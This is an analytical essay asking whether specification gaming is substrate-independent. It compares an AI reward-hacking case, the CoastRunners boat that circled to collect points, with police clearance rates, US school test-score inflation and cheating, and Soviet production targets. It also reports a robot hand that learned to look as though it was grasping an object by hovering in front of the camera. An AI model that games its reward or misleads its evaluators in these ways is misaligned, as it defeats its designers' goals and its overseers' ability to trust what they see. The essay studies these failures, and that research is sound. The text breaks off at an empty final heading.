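# Metric gaming in human institutions as a test of whether specification gaming is substrate-independent

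## What is being compared, and what would count as a shared mechanism?

Metric gaming is raising a score in an institution by means that do not serve the score's purpose. Specification gaming is the same behaviour in a machine. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the result its designers intended. Sociologists have described the human form since at least 1940, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from machines. They compare a program that collects its reward without doing the task to a student who gets marks without learning by copying a classmate's homework.

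Gaming might be substrate-independent, meaning that it arises in anything that pushes up a score, whether it is a group of people, a bureaucracy, a neural network or an evolving population. Or the human form might depend on an understanding of what the score is for, which simple machines lack.

### A police department and a boat

In the 1960s some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and believed that many of the confessions were false. The psychologist Donald Campbell retold the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) and described a simpler evasion, in which officers left complaints unrecorded or waited to record them until they had solved the crime. Nobody else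 kept a record of complaints, so the omission was hard to catch.

The machine case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the trained program steered its boat in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored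 on average 20% higher than human players.

The boat made no mistake by the standard of its reward, since no normal run of the course could score as high. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, rewarding a learner for steps along the way as well as for the final result. These intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position on the course and rewards the boat only for the change in value as it moves. A boat that leaves a point and returns to it then gains no net reward (setting aside the discount that learning algorithms usually apply to later rewards). The targets in CoastRunners gave a new reward every time the boat hit them, so it could keep scoring by hitting the same three repeatedly.

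The two cases have the same parts. The vocabulary below is close to that of *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which calls the principal the "regulator".

| Term | Meaning | Clearance rates | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the people who set a measure want to achieve | Catching the people who commit crimes | Finishing the race fast |
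| Proxy | The measurable stand-in for the goal | The clearance rate | The game score |
| Principal | Whoever or whatever sets the proxy and acts on it | Administrators, under public pressure | OpenAI's researchers |
| Agent | Whoever or whatever the proxy rewards, trains or selects | Police officers and departments | The program that steers the boat |
| Optimizer | Any process that tends to raise a score | The officers' own planning and bargaining | The learning algorithm |

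John and colleagues require only that an agent have several ways of producing the proxy and that feedback can influence which one it uses, so an agent need not be conscious. The cases differ most in the last two rows of the table. The police officers were both agent and optimizer, because they worked out how to raise the rate and then did it. In the boat race, a learning algorithm did the optimizing and produced the program that steered the boat. John and colleagues divide machine cases differently, treating the candidate strategies as the agents and the AI architecture as the regulator. So anyone who asks whether "the machine" understood its score has to say which part they mean.

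Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal after someone starts using it to reward or select. An audit measure is a second, unrewarded measure of the same goal, which lets an observer tell proxy failure from real improvement. In the boat case, looking at the screen was enough to tell them apart. The police case had no audit measure, because the police kept the only record of complaints.

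### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Campbell drew what he called "pessimistic laws" from clearance rates and similar cases. According to these laws, the more a quantitative indicator influences a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. These are separate kinds of damage. Leaving complaints unrecorded makes the clearance rate misleading, while trading lighter sentences for false confessions damages criminal justice itself.

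Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". Some of it came from Chicago, where elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. People in the region nonetheless distrusted the vote count and trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made no use of the census until recently. If that is right, the stakes attached to a number matter more than how easy it is to falsify. But the comparison rests on the reputations of the two counts and on Campbell's judgement that they were deserved.

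Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, arrived at a similar rule from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on only limited observation.

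Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes a later and sharper example from Britain, the "corset", which limited how fast banks could add interest-bearing deposits. Banks learned to route business around it in forms that sterling M3, the official target measure, did not count. Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England knew about this evasion but underestimated its size. When the government removed the corset in the summer of 1980, they expected the returning business to raise sterling M3 by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%.

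The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was rephrasing the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put Goodhart's law in similar terms the year before. Goodhart originally described a statistical relationship that "will tend to" collapse, wording that Goodhart (2006) kept when applying the law to the euro area. Strathern's version is broader and stronger, because it covers every measure and doesn't allow for partial failures, which John and colleagues consider common.

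Some scholars think Goodhart's law should carry Campbell's name. Jeff Rodamar concluded in 2018 that Campbell was first, according to the research notes *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*. Campbell gave talks on the idea in May and October 1974, with forerunners from around 1969, while Goodhart's version dates from July 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence. Neither man was the first to notice the problem, and Campbell cited studies of Soviet factories from the 1950s.

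For the comparison with machines, what Campbell and Goodhart each described matters more than who described it first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with the observation that people try to exploit metrics, and Goodhart with the observation that inferences about a system break down when its rules change. Goodhart's own account does not support a strict division between a law about scheming people and a law about statistics. He writes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes. He adds that the authorities may overlook manipulation so they can claim success, in which case the principal is gaming the measure too.

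### Three claims under one name

"Gaming is substrate-independent" can mean at least three things. The weakest is an outcome claim, that the same result, a rising score that does not serve its goal, occurs in different substrates. A stronger conditions claim is that certain conditions, such as an imperfect proxy and pressure to raise it, tend to produce gaming whatever the agent is made of. The strongest of the three is a process claim, that what happens inside the agent is also the same.

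The outcome claim can be true while the process claim is false. Clearance rates and boat scores both rose without advancing the goals they were meant to track. But the false confessions resulted from a bargain between people who knew what the rate counted and what each of them stood to gain. The boat-racing program learned to circle through trial and reward, and its training contained no information about what a race is for.

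The claims also need different evidence. A few well-documented cases are enough for the outcome claim. The conditions claim needs cases in which a better proxy or weaker pressure made gaming rarer. A catalogue of failures cannot provide these because it leaves out the proxies that worked. The process claim needs evidence of what happens inside the agent, or behaviour that only one kind of process would produce.

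These claims are easy to confuse because the word "mechanism" fits two of them. John and colleagues argue that the many known cases share a "fundamental unifying mechanism" and are not just superficially similar. They also accept that the physical mechanisms differ from case to case, so they are defending the conditions claim described above.

The conditions claim is enough to guess whether an unfamiliar optimizer will game its score. But stopping it with the threat of an inspection requires some knowledge of its process, since a threat has no effect on an agent that cannot register it.

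### Two rival explanations

One explanation is that optimizing any imperfect proxy is enough to cause the failure. Manheim gives the example of a coach who selects basketball players by height. Height correlates with skill, but among the very tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who selects hard on height will therefore get less skill than the overall correlation suggests, even though no candidate has done anything to cause this. The failure in this example is mild, since the team is only less skilled than expected.

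*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_G(\pi)$ be the proxy score and the goal value that the policy achieves on average. The pair is unhackable if raising the proxy never lowers the goal:

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_G(\pi') \ge J_G(\pi) \quad \text{for all policies } \pi, \pi'.$$

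If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random, the pair is unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant or, trivially, if both rank all policies alike. Roughly, this is because both averages are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions point in different directions, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

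This result favours the optimization explanation because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows. It guarantees that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal, but not that a given optimizer will find that change. The paper also proves that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, which is a reason to expect trouble in practice.

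The rival explanation is that human gaming comes from strategic understanding, an agent's knowledge of how it is scored and what the score was meant to achieve. On this view, human and machine gaming look alike only because both are described from the outside, in terms of the score. Radix UK's *Big data*, which draws on an interview with Goodhart, treats his law as a statement about how people behave, with frontline staff learning to make their numbers look better. People can also devise a scheme that nobody has yet rewarded and recruit others to it. The false confessions, for example, needed a burglar, the police and a prosecutor to see the same opportunity.

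Some standard remedies assume this kind of understanding. Manheim recommends keeping metrics secret, randomizing them, or choosing them after the fact. For example, students graded by where they sit will distort the measure less if they do not know about it. Secrecy works against agents who would otherwise work out the rule and act on it. It does much less against a learning algorithm that receives the score after every attempt, because the algorithm can learn to raise its score without being told the rule.

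Both explanations could be partly right, since understanding could speed up something that would happen anyway. John and colleagues accept that human intentions are important in the social cases, and deny only that proxy failure requires them. The disagreement is over whether police officers who kept their incentives but no longer knew how the clearance rate worked would still have drifted towards raising it by useless means.

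### Telling the explanations apart

Nobody can run that experiment on a police department, so the evidence has to be indirect. Three observations can serve as a working tool for sorting cases, though none of the sources above proposed them as a test.

One way to tell strategic understanding from a blind process is to check whether gaming appeared before the agent could have learned it from feedback. A strategic agent can read the rules and game them on the first day, while a blind process has to find a trick by chance and then repeat it because it was rewarded. Early gaming can mislead, however, because the agent may have learned it elsewhere. A manager may bring a trick from a previous factory, and a neural network trained on human writing has already processed many accounts of people gaming scores. The check therefore has to cover the agent's whole past, including its experience before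 the current metric.

Concealment is also relevant, because an agent that hides its methods seems to know that the principal would object. The boat circled in plain view. The officers who left complaints unrecorded are harder to classify, because their method itself consisted of leaving no trace. Behaviour that functions as deception also doesn't prove that the agent understands what it is doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Training could produce this without the system having any notion of an evaluator, as long as evaluators approved of what they saw. Some people who game a metric, meanwhile, have nothing to hide. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* distinguishes people who merely adjust their behaviour to a metric from people who have come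 to mistake the metric for the real thing.

The most informative observation is whether gaming changes when the agent's beliefs about being checked change but the checking itself does not. If inspections become more frequent and gaming slowly declines, penalties alone could explain it, since a blind learner that received them would show the same decline. But if officers hear of an inspection that never takes place, and the doubtful confessions stop the same week, penalties cannot be the cause, because there were none.

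## What did schools do when test scores became targets?

American schools are a good place to look for proxy failure because pupils take several tests and only some carry consequences. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and to judge schools by the results. Some states and cities already did so. The goal was for pupils to learn more, and the proxy was their test scores. The agents were teachers and principals, whose evaluations and sometimes pay or jobs depended on those scores.

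The mildest response was to spend more lesson time on the subjects the state tested and less on the others. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, review the American research and treat this as a well-documented form of gaming. Whether it is gaming depends on the state's goal. Schools gave the state what it wanted if it was willing to give up some history for more maths, but not if it wanted everything else left intact.

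Coaching goes a step further by changing how teachers teach the tested subject itself. Teachers spend lessons on practice tests, on tricks for particular types of question, or on the few topics they expect to come up. Texas made this easy by publishing the questions from its main test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), after each sitting. The next year's questions were new but looked much the same in format, wording and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare their teachers or pupils.

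### Measuring score inflation

Coaching can teach pupils something real, so a rise in scores after coaching could be learning, familiarity with the test, or both. Score inflation is the part of the rise that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject. Researchers estimate it by looking for the same rise on an audit measure, a test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to coach for:

$$\text{inflation} \approx \frac{\text{gain on the rewarded test}}{\text{its standard deviation}} - \frac{\text{gain on the audit test}}{\text{its standard deviation}}$$

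Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread, puts both tests on a common scale. Daniel Koretz and others at the research organization RAND made such comparisons through the 1990s. The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the country, with no consequences for their schools.

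Scores on TAAS, the Texas state test, had risen so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998 on TAAS and on NAEP, a national test used as a check. On TAAS, the gain was between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, it was 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and pupils in the rest of the country improved by about as much. Roughly 60 to 70% of the apparent improvement on TAAS therefore did not show up on NAEP.

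The gap between black and white pupils' scores narrowed sharply on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 it was about half as wide on TAAS as on NAEP. An official who relied on TAAS would have concluded that Texas was closing the gap.

In a smaller study by the same team, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, other tests in maths and science. Pupils' scores on the two maths tests had a correlation of 0.46. Averaging over a whole school normally strengthens such a relationship because individual luck cancels out, but the correlation between school averages was only 0.02. A school's TAAS maths average therefore barely predicted its average on the other maths test. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from 20 schools that they had not chosen to be representative.

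The difference between two tests can reflect more than score inflation. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP followed a national framework, so NAEP may not have measured some real learning in Texas. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, although this should affect the trend only if their effort changes over time. Klein and colleagues did not establish what caused the discrepancy. They considered narrow test preparation a plausible explanation, and it fits what Texas teachers told other researchers about how they used class time.

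A different RAND team had praised Texas for its NAEP results a few months earlier, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the two reports. The reports conflict less than they seem to, because Texas fourth graders made large maths gains on NAEP, well above the national trend, and even larger gains on TAAS. Real improvement and score inflation can occur in the same classrooms, so auditors have to estimate how much of a gain is real.

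Machine-learning researchers make a similar comparison when they test a model on held-out data, which are examples not used in its training. A model that has memorized its training examples, or picked up quirks peculiar to them, will do well on those and worse on the held-out ones. The parallel with Texas is loose in one respect, because TAAS questions were new every year. Pupils could not have memorized the answers, so in that sense each TAAS was already held out. But the style of the questions stayed the same, and only a test that other people had built to a different plan could show how much of the gain depended on that style.

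Testing on held-out data can also fail to reveal a badly chosen score. If OpenAI had moved its boat to a new course and counted points in the same way, a program that had learned to circle might still have scored well. An audit needs a different way of measuring the goal as well as new questions.

### When teaching to the test works

Many supporters of testing want teachers to teach to the test. Under their plan, a state writes down what pupils should know, bases a test on it, and uses the results to get teachers to cover that material. If the test is good, preparing pupils for it means teaching the curriculum.

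Ho and Polikoff conclude that holding schools to account often improves average achievement, perhaps mainly in maths and the early grades. They cite a study by Dee and Jacob which found that No Child Left Behind raised elementary maths scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores came from NAEP, a separate national test, so coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain the gain. In 2011, however, the National Research Council judged the effects on low-stakes tests to be small overall and effectively zero for a number of programmes. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies with better methods and partly to disagreement over what counts as a small effect, since they consider 0.2 standard deviations substantial.

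The defence works when the easiest way to raise the score is to teach the subject. A teacher who knows which 20 words will be in a spelling test can teach only those, but if the examiner draws 20 at random from a list of 2,000, the teacher has to teach the whole list. NAEP gets some of this protection by giving each pupil only a sample of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more than one child could answer in the time. Klein and colleagues suggested that states draw questions from banks of thousands and stop using the same test to judge both pupils and schools. The test also has to include the things people care about that are hard to examine, such as essay writing, which a random draw of spelling words doesn't measure.

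### Pupils near the pass mark, and pupils who did not sit the test

Even a good test can create bad incentives if the state summarizes the results badly. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's rating depended on the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Moving a pupil from just below that mark to just above it improved the rating, but a much larger gain by a pupil who still fell short did not. Teachers therefore had a reason to concentrate on the pupils just below the mark, known as "bubble kids".

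Several studies suggest that some teachers focused their help on pupils close to the proficiency mark. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), as reviewed by Ho and Polikoff, found that these pupils received most of the benefits of accountability. In *Measure for Measure*, Jennings and Sohn (2014) found that the effect of accountability pressure on inequality between pupils depended on the test, with no effect on low-stakes tests of similar reading and maths skills. They also found suggestive evidence that the lowest-performing schools rationed help in this way the most. But other researchers have looked for this pattern in achievement data and not found it, so it is probably not universal.

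Pass rates can mislead even when nobody games them. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. The pass rate will rise by about 4 percentage points at a school where half the pupils pass, but by only about 1.6 points at a school where 90% already pass, because fewer of its pupils are near the pass mark. Measures of growth avoid the single cut-off, but if the state rewards a school for improving on last year's scores, the school has an incentive to keep the earlier scores low.

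A school can also raise its average by keeping weak pupils out of the test. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that elementary schools in a large urban Texas district disproportionately excluded low-achieving pupils from TAAS through special-education and language exemptions, while some pupils simply had no score. The gains that followed did not appear on the low-stakes Stanford Achievement Test. Exclusion is worse than coaching, since coached pupils are at least taught something. It can also distort the test used to check the gains. Klein and colleagues pointed to evidence that Texas had excluded more pupils with disabilities over time while the country as a whole excluded fewer, so even the state's modest NAEP gains may have been too high.

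In a 2016 study that Ho and Polikoff also review, Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. Schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their pupils' scores, and those pupils went on to attend and finish college at higher rates and to earn more at 25. Earnings at 25 are a very good audit measure because no school was coaching for them. In higher-performing schools the same accountability system did harm, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test. The same rules thus produced real improvement in some schools and gaming in others, which is a problem for any version of the conditions claim in which an imperfect proxy plus pressure is enough to predict gaming. It also seems to matter which ways of raising the score are open to the agent and how difficult each one is.

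### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The worst response was to falsify the answers. A cheating scandal in Atlanta ended with 11 racketeering convictions. Scandals show that cheating happens, but not how common it is. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) estimates this for Chicago, using question-by-question answers from pupils in grades 3 to 7 who took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. The data cover more than 40,000 classroom-years.

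Two signs suggested that a teacher had changed pupils' answers. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then barely grew, or fell, the next. Pupils tend to keep what they have learned, but a gain that comes from changed answers disappears when they move on. The second was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils. A more careful teacher might scatter the changes, but could still leave weak pupils with the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

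Either sign can occur by chance in an honest classroom, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classrooms that had both and subtracted the number that chance would produce:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{cheat}} = N_{\text{both}} - N \times S \times A$$

Here $N$ is the number of classrooms, $S$ is the share of honest classrooms with a suspicious jump in scores, and $A$ is the share with suspicious answers. If each share were 5% and the two signs were unrelated, chance would put both signs in two or three classrooms out of every thousand. Jacob and Levitt count anything above that as cheating. Nobody knows which classrooms are honest, so they estimated each share from classrooms that were only slightly above average on the other sign. The two signs were almost unrelated across most of the data, but score jumps suddenly became much more common among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers.

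Teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of the test's four parts in an estimated 3.4 to 5.6% of classrooms a year. That estimate is probably too low. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering answer sheets themselves. It flagged fewer than 4% of classes in which they had changed three answers for a quarter of the pupils, and about 90% of classes in which they had changed nine answers for every pupil. It also flagged nearly 40% of simulated classes in which an outstanding teacher had honestly produced an equally large gain, though gains of that size are very rare.

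*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a check of its method for detecting cheating, in which the Chicago school district retested 117 classes a few weeks after the spring 2002 test. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. Classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points in reading, slightly more than the 15 points a typical pupil gains in a year. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, presumably the ones with good teachers, went up slightly. A randomly chosen group lost 2.3 points, with reading and maths pooled. Reduced effort on a test that didn't count can't explain the difference, because it would have affected every group. The results in maths were similar but less pronounced. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

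Stronger incentives brought more cheating. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and threatened to replace the staff of schools that did not improve. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Jacob and Levitt estimated that, in classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given part of the test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Their later summary in Education Next, *To Catch a Cheat*, gives somewhat smaller relative increases of 29% and 43%. Classrooms one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

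### Which responses needed understanding?

Altering answers is the clearest case of strategic understanding, because a teacher has to know which answers are right, which pupils' scores count, and that the district would object. Cheating was more common in classes where more of the scores counted towards the school's results. Teachers hid their cheating, but they coached pupils openly and described the coaching to researchers who asked. It is harder to tell whether schools excluded pupils strategically, because an exemption leaves a public record but the reason for granting it may be private.

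The timing of the gaming is weaker evidence of how it arose. A teacher can read the rules and pick out the "bubble kids", students near the passing score, before the first test, without learning from feedback. But teaching could also drift towards tested content through trial and reward. A teacher who repeats lessons that seemed to precede good results, and drops the rest, will end up teaching more of what is on the test without ever thinking about the gap between the score and its purpose. The Texas figures are compatible with either account because they are four-year averages and don't record what teachers were thinking.

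Chicago comes closest to the third observation, a change in behaviour when only beliefs have changed. The city threatened to replace schools' staff but never did so at any elementary school in the period Jacob and Levitt studied, yet cheating in weak classrooms rose. A learner shaped only by penalties it has already received could not respond to a penalty that never came. But other penalties were carried out, which makes the case less clear. Schools were put on probation, which staff dreaded. Pupils who missed the promotion standard repeated the year, so some teachers may have cheated to protect their pupils rather than their jobs.

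The retests may also have deterred cheating. Education Next reported that, in a preliminary analysis, cheating seemed to have declined in 2003, the year after the retests. Direct penalties could explain the decline if it was limited to the classrooms under investigation, but a wider decline would probably mean that other teachers had heard about the retests and decided not to cheat.

Teacher cheating, the response that most plainly required understanding what the score was for, did little to raise Chicago's average. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if every teacher who cheated because of the new policies had raised reading scores by two grade levels, the city's average would have risen by only about a hundredth of a grade level. Yet they noted that much of the gain under high-stakes testing was specific to the test. Coaching and a drift towards tested content are more likely than cheating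 to explain that larger effect, and they are also the responses that could most easily have arisen without any understanding of what the score was for.

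## How did Soviet enterprises meet their production targets?

Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it did well, so its manager had to consider how current output would affect the next target. Chicago schools did not face a higher pass mark because they had done well the year before. Soviet planning can therefore show whether agents look ahead when they game a measure, which the school cases could not.

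The goal of a plan was to supply the goods the economy needed. The proxy was plan fulfilment, a factory's or farm's output as a percentage of its target. The planners and ministries were the principals, and the managers were the agents.

### Targets and bonuses

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Industry, construction and transport usually counted output in roubles at fixed plan prices, while food and timber quotas were measured by weight or volume.

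A factory director whose monthly output fell 1% short of target lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of court and party archives, cites these figures from work the economist Joseph Berliner published in 1957. Other members of the management team shared in the bonus, and repeated failure could do lasting damage to a career.

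Whether an enterprise fulfilled its plan also depended as much on how hard its target was as on how well the factory performed. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text from the reform period, pointed out that an enterprise with a tight plan might fall slightly short of it, and argued that its real contribution to the economy was what counted. But planners could not easily set equally hard targets for everyone. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole explain in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that a firm generally knows more than the central planner about what it can produce. Planners therefore used results to revise their targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to help set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

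### The ratchet effect

A ratchet is a wheel that turns only one way. The ratchet effect is the loss of effort that follows when good results raise the next target. Suppose that meeting a target pays 30, each unit above it pays 1, and next year's target equals this year's output. If $q_t$ is output in year $t$ and $T_t$ is the target, the bonus is

$$B_t = \begin{cases} 30 + (q_t - T_t) & \text{if } q_t \ge T_t \\ 0 & \text{if } q_t < T_t \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } T_{t+1} = q_t.$$

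The factory can make 110 units this year but only 104 next year, perhaps because a machine is wearing out. Its first target is 100.

| Manager's choice | Output | Targets | Bonuses | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce everything possible | 110, then 104 | 100, then 110 | 40, then 0 | 40 |
| Hold back | 102, then 103 | 100, then 102 | 32, then 31 | 63 |
| Produce everything, with the target fixed at 100 | 110, then 104 | 100, then 100 | 40, then 34 | 74 |

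A manager who considers only this year's bonus produces 110 units and earns no bonus next year. One who holds back earns over 50% more across the two years. Under a fixed target, this year's bonus would not conflict with next year's, and the economy would get 214 units instead of 205.

Most of the damage comes from the manager losing the whole bonus when output falls short of the target. If the manager makes anything from 100 to 104 units in the first year and the full 104 in the second, the two bonuses always add up to 64. Each extra unit in the first year adds 1 to that year's bonus and takes 1 off the next, so extra effort is neither rewarded nor penalized. If the manager makes more than 104 in the first year, the next target is out of reach and the manager loses the whole second bonus. Making 103 instead of 104 in the second year reduces that year's bonus by 1 but makes the third year's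 target easier.

The planner would do better to promise to keep the target at 100. But once the factory has made 110, the planner will be tempted to ask for 110 again, and a manager who expects this will not believe the promise. Laffont and Tirole (1988) study this problem in a two-period model. The principal (here, the planner) sees the first result, updates its beliefs about the ability of the agent (the manager) and offers new terms. An able agent who performs well therefore gets a harder second contract. In such models, agents of different ability tend to produce similar first results, so the principal learns little about their ability.

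Under an ordinary bonus scheme, a manager tries to convince superiors that output will be low. Soviet reformers tried to correct this by making the bonus depend on the size of the target as well as on its fulfilment, a reform that Weitzman analyses in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. Suppose a manager expects to produce 105 units and earns 2 for every unit of the target, plus 1 for every unit above it, but loses 3 for every unit below it. A target of 105 pays 210, while a target of 100 or 110 pays only 205, so the manager does best by naming the true figure. But if a good result this year leads to harder terms next year, the manager still has a reason to produce less than the factory could.

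### The unit of measurement

Planners also had to choose what to count. Targets in tonnes rewarded heavy products and penalized savings on materials, while targets in roubles rewarded expensive products made from expensive materials. Transport enterprises with targets in tonne-kilometres gained by carrying heavy goods long distances. Enterprises tended to neglect spare parts under any of these targets, because a finished machine usually added more to the total than the small parts needed to repair an old one.

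The most famous example is a joke from a 1954 cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which a factory has met its plan with a single gigantic nail, held up by cranes. A worker asks who needs the nail, and the manager replies that the important thing is to have fulfilled the plan. The magazine regularly returned to this theme. In a Russian-language study of *Krokodil* from 1953 to 1964, Klinova and Trofimov (2017) found that its unflattering portraits of economic managers focused most on practices that harmed the state, such as mismanagement and bureaucracy.

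In 1957 Newsweek reported a longer version as fact. A nail factory in Kuibyshev had supposedly made only small nails when its quota was set by number, then only large ones when planners switched to weight. The report did not name the factory, and later writers repeated the story with even less detail. The cartoonist may have exaggerated a real case. Still, without an identifiable factory, the story illustrates the incentive but is poor evidence that anyone acted on it.

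Michael Ellman's book *Planning Problems in the USSR* describes a factory that avoided switching to better models of chemical equipment because they were lighter and planners measured its output by weight. Targets in roubles had a similar weakness. According to *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, planners from 1928 to 1950 valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". Products introduced later had no price from that year and had to be assigned one, so producers pushed for high prices. The pricing system limited this inflation but did not end it.

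Counts of actual goods can be used to check output targets set in roubles. In a paper that has since been declassified, the CIA made this comparison for 1977, a year with unusually detailed figures. The value of industrial output grew by 5.7%, slightly more than planned, and all but two industrial ministries met their plans. Yet output fell short of the plan for more than two-thirds of the commodities with published figures. The actual results may have been worse, because Soviet statisticians often left out bad ones.

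Inflated prices or a shift towards expensive products could explain the gap. But superiors could revise a ministry's plan during the year, so some ministries may have met their targets because those targets were lowered. The comparison shows that plan fulfilment was a poor guide to the supply of particular goods, but not how much of the gap came from gaming by factories.

### Rushed work and borrowed output

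Deadlines encouraged managers to rush work at the end of a period and neglect its quality. In Chelyabinsk, builders finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of 1960, local leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs to housing added in 1958 cost 16 million roubles, and repairs to housing added in 1959 cost another 11 million.

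Other managers reported work before they had done it. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow on 31 August that it had met its August plan, which it actually completed on 15 September. As a result, it still had 44% of the September plan to complete on 30 September. It reported that plan complete on 2 October and finished it on 15 October. The provincial party knew and encouraged the factory to catch up quietly. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition for its reported output, and its workers, who knew it had not earned the prize, began to complain.

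Managers who wanted a safer margin hid spare capacity. One textile factory met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan raised its apparent yields by growing cotton on undeclared land. Harrison found only five such cases in the party files and suggests that hidden reserves usually worked. Investigators discovered these five because the managers had committed other offences and an insider reported them.

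### Goods that did not exist

Some Soviet managers added fictional goods, known in Russian as *pripiski*, to their reports. A factory waiting for supplies would notice that they had not arrived, so managers often brought the buyer into the fraud.

In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, Ukraine, were short of potatoes. They gave the managers of local collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons, which the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state's buying office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton, and the farms would have to buy back any potatoes they failed to deliver at the retail price of 700 roubles. In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they paid. On paper, the farms had met their plan, and the buying office had bought potatoes and resold them at the proper margin. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and the cities of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

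Elsewhere officials supplied the same goods to the state twice. In 1958 a district of Kalinin province, north-west of Moscow, was going to miss its target for dairy products, so a dozen farms sent agents to buy them in city shops. The farms then sold them to the state for less than they had paid. They obtained only one and a half tons this way, which people in the cities would otherwise have eaten.

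### Detection and punishment

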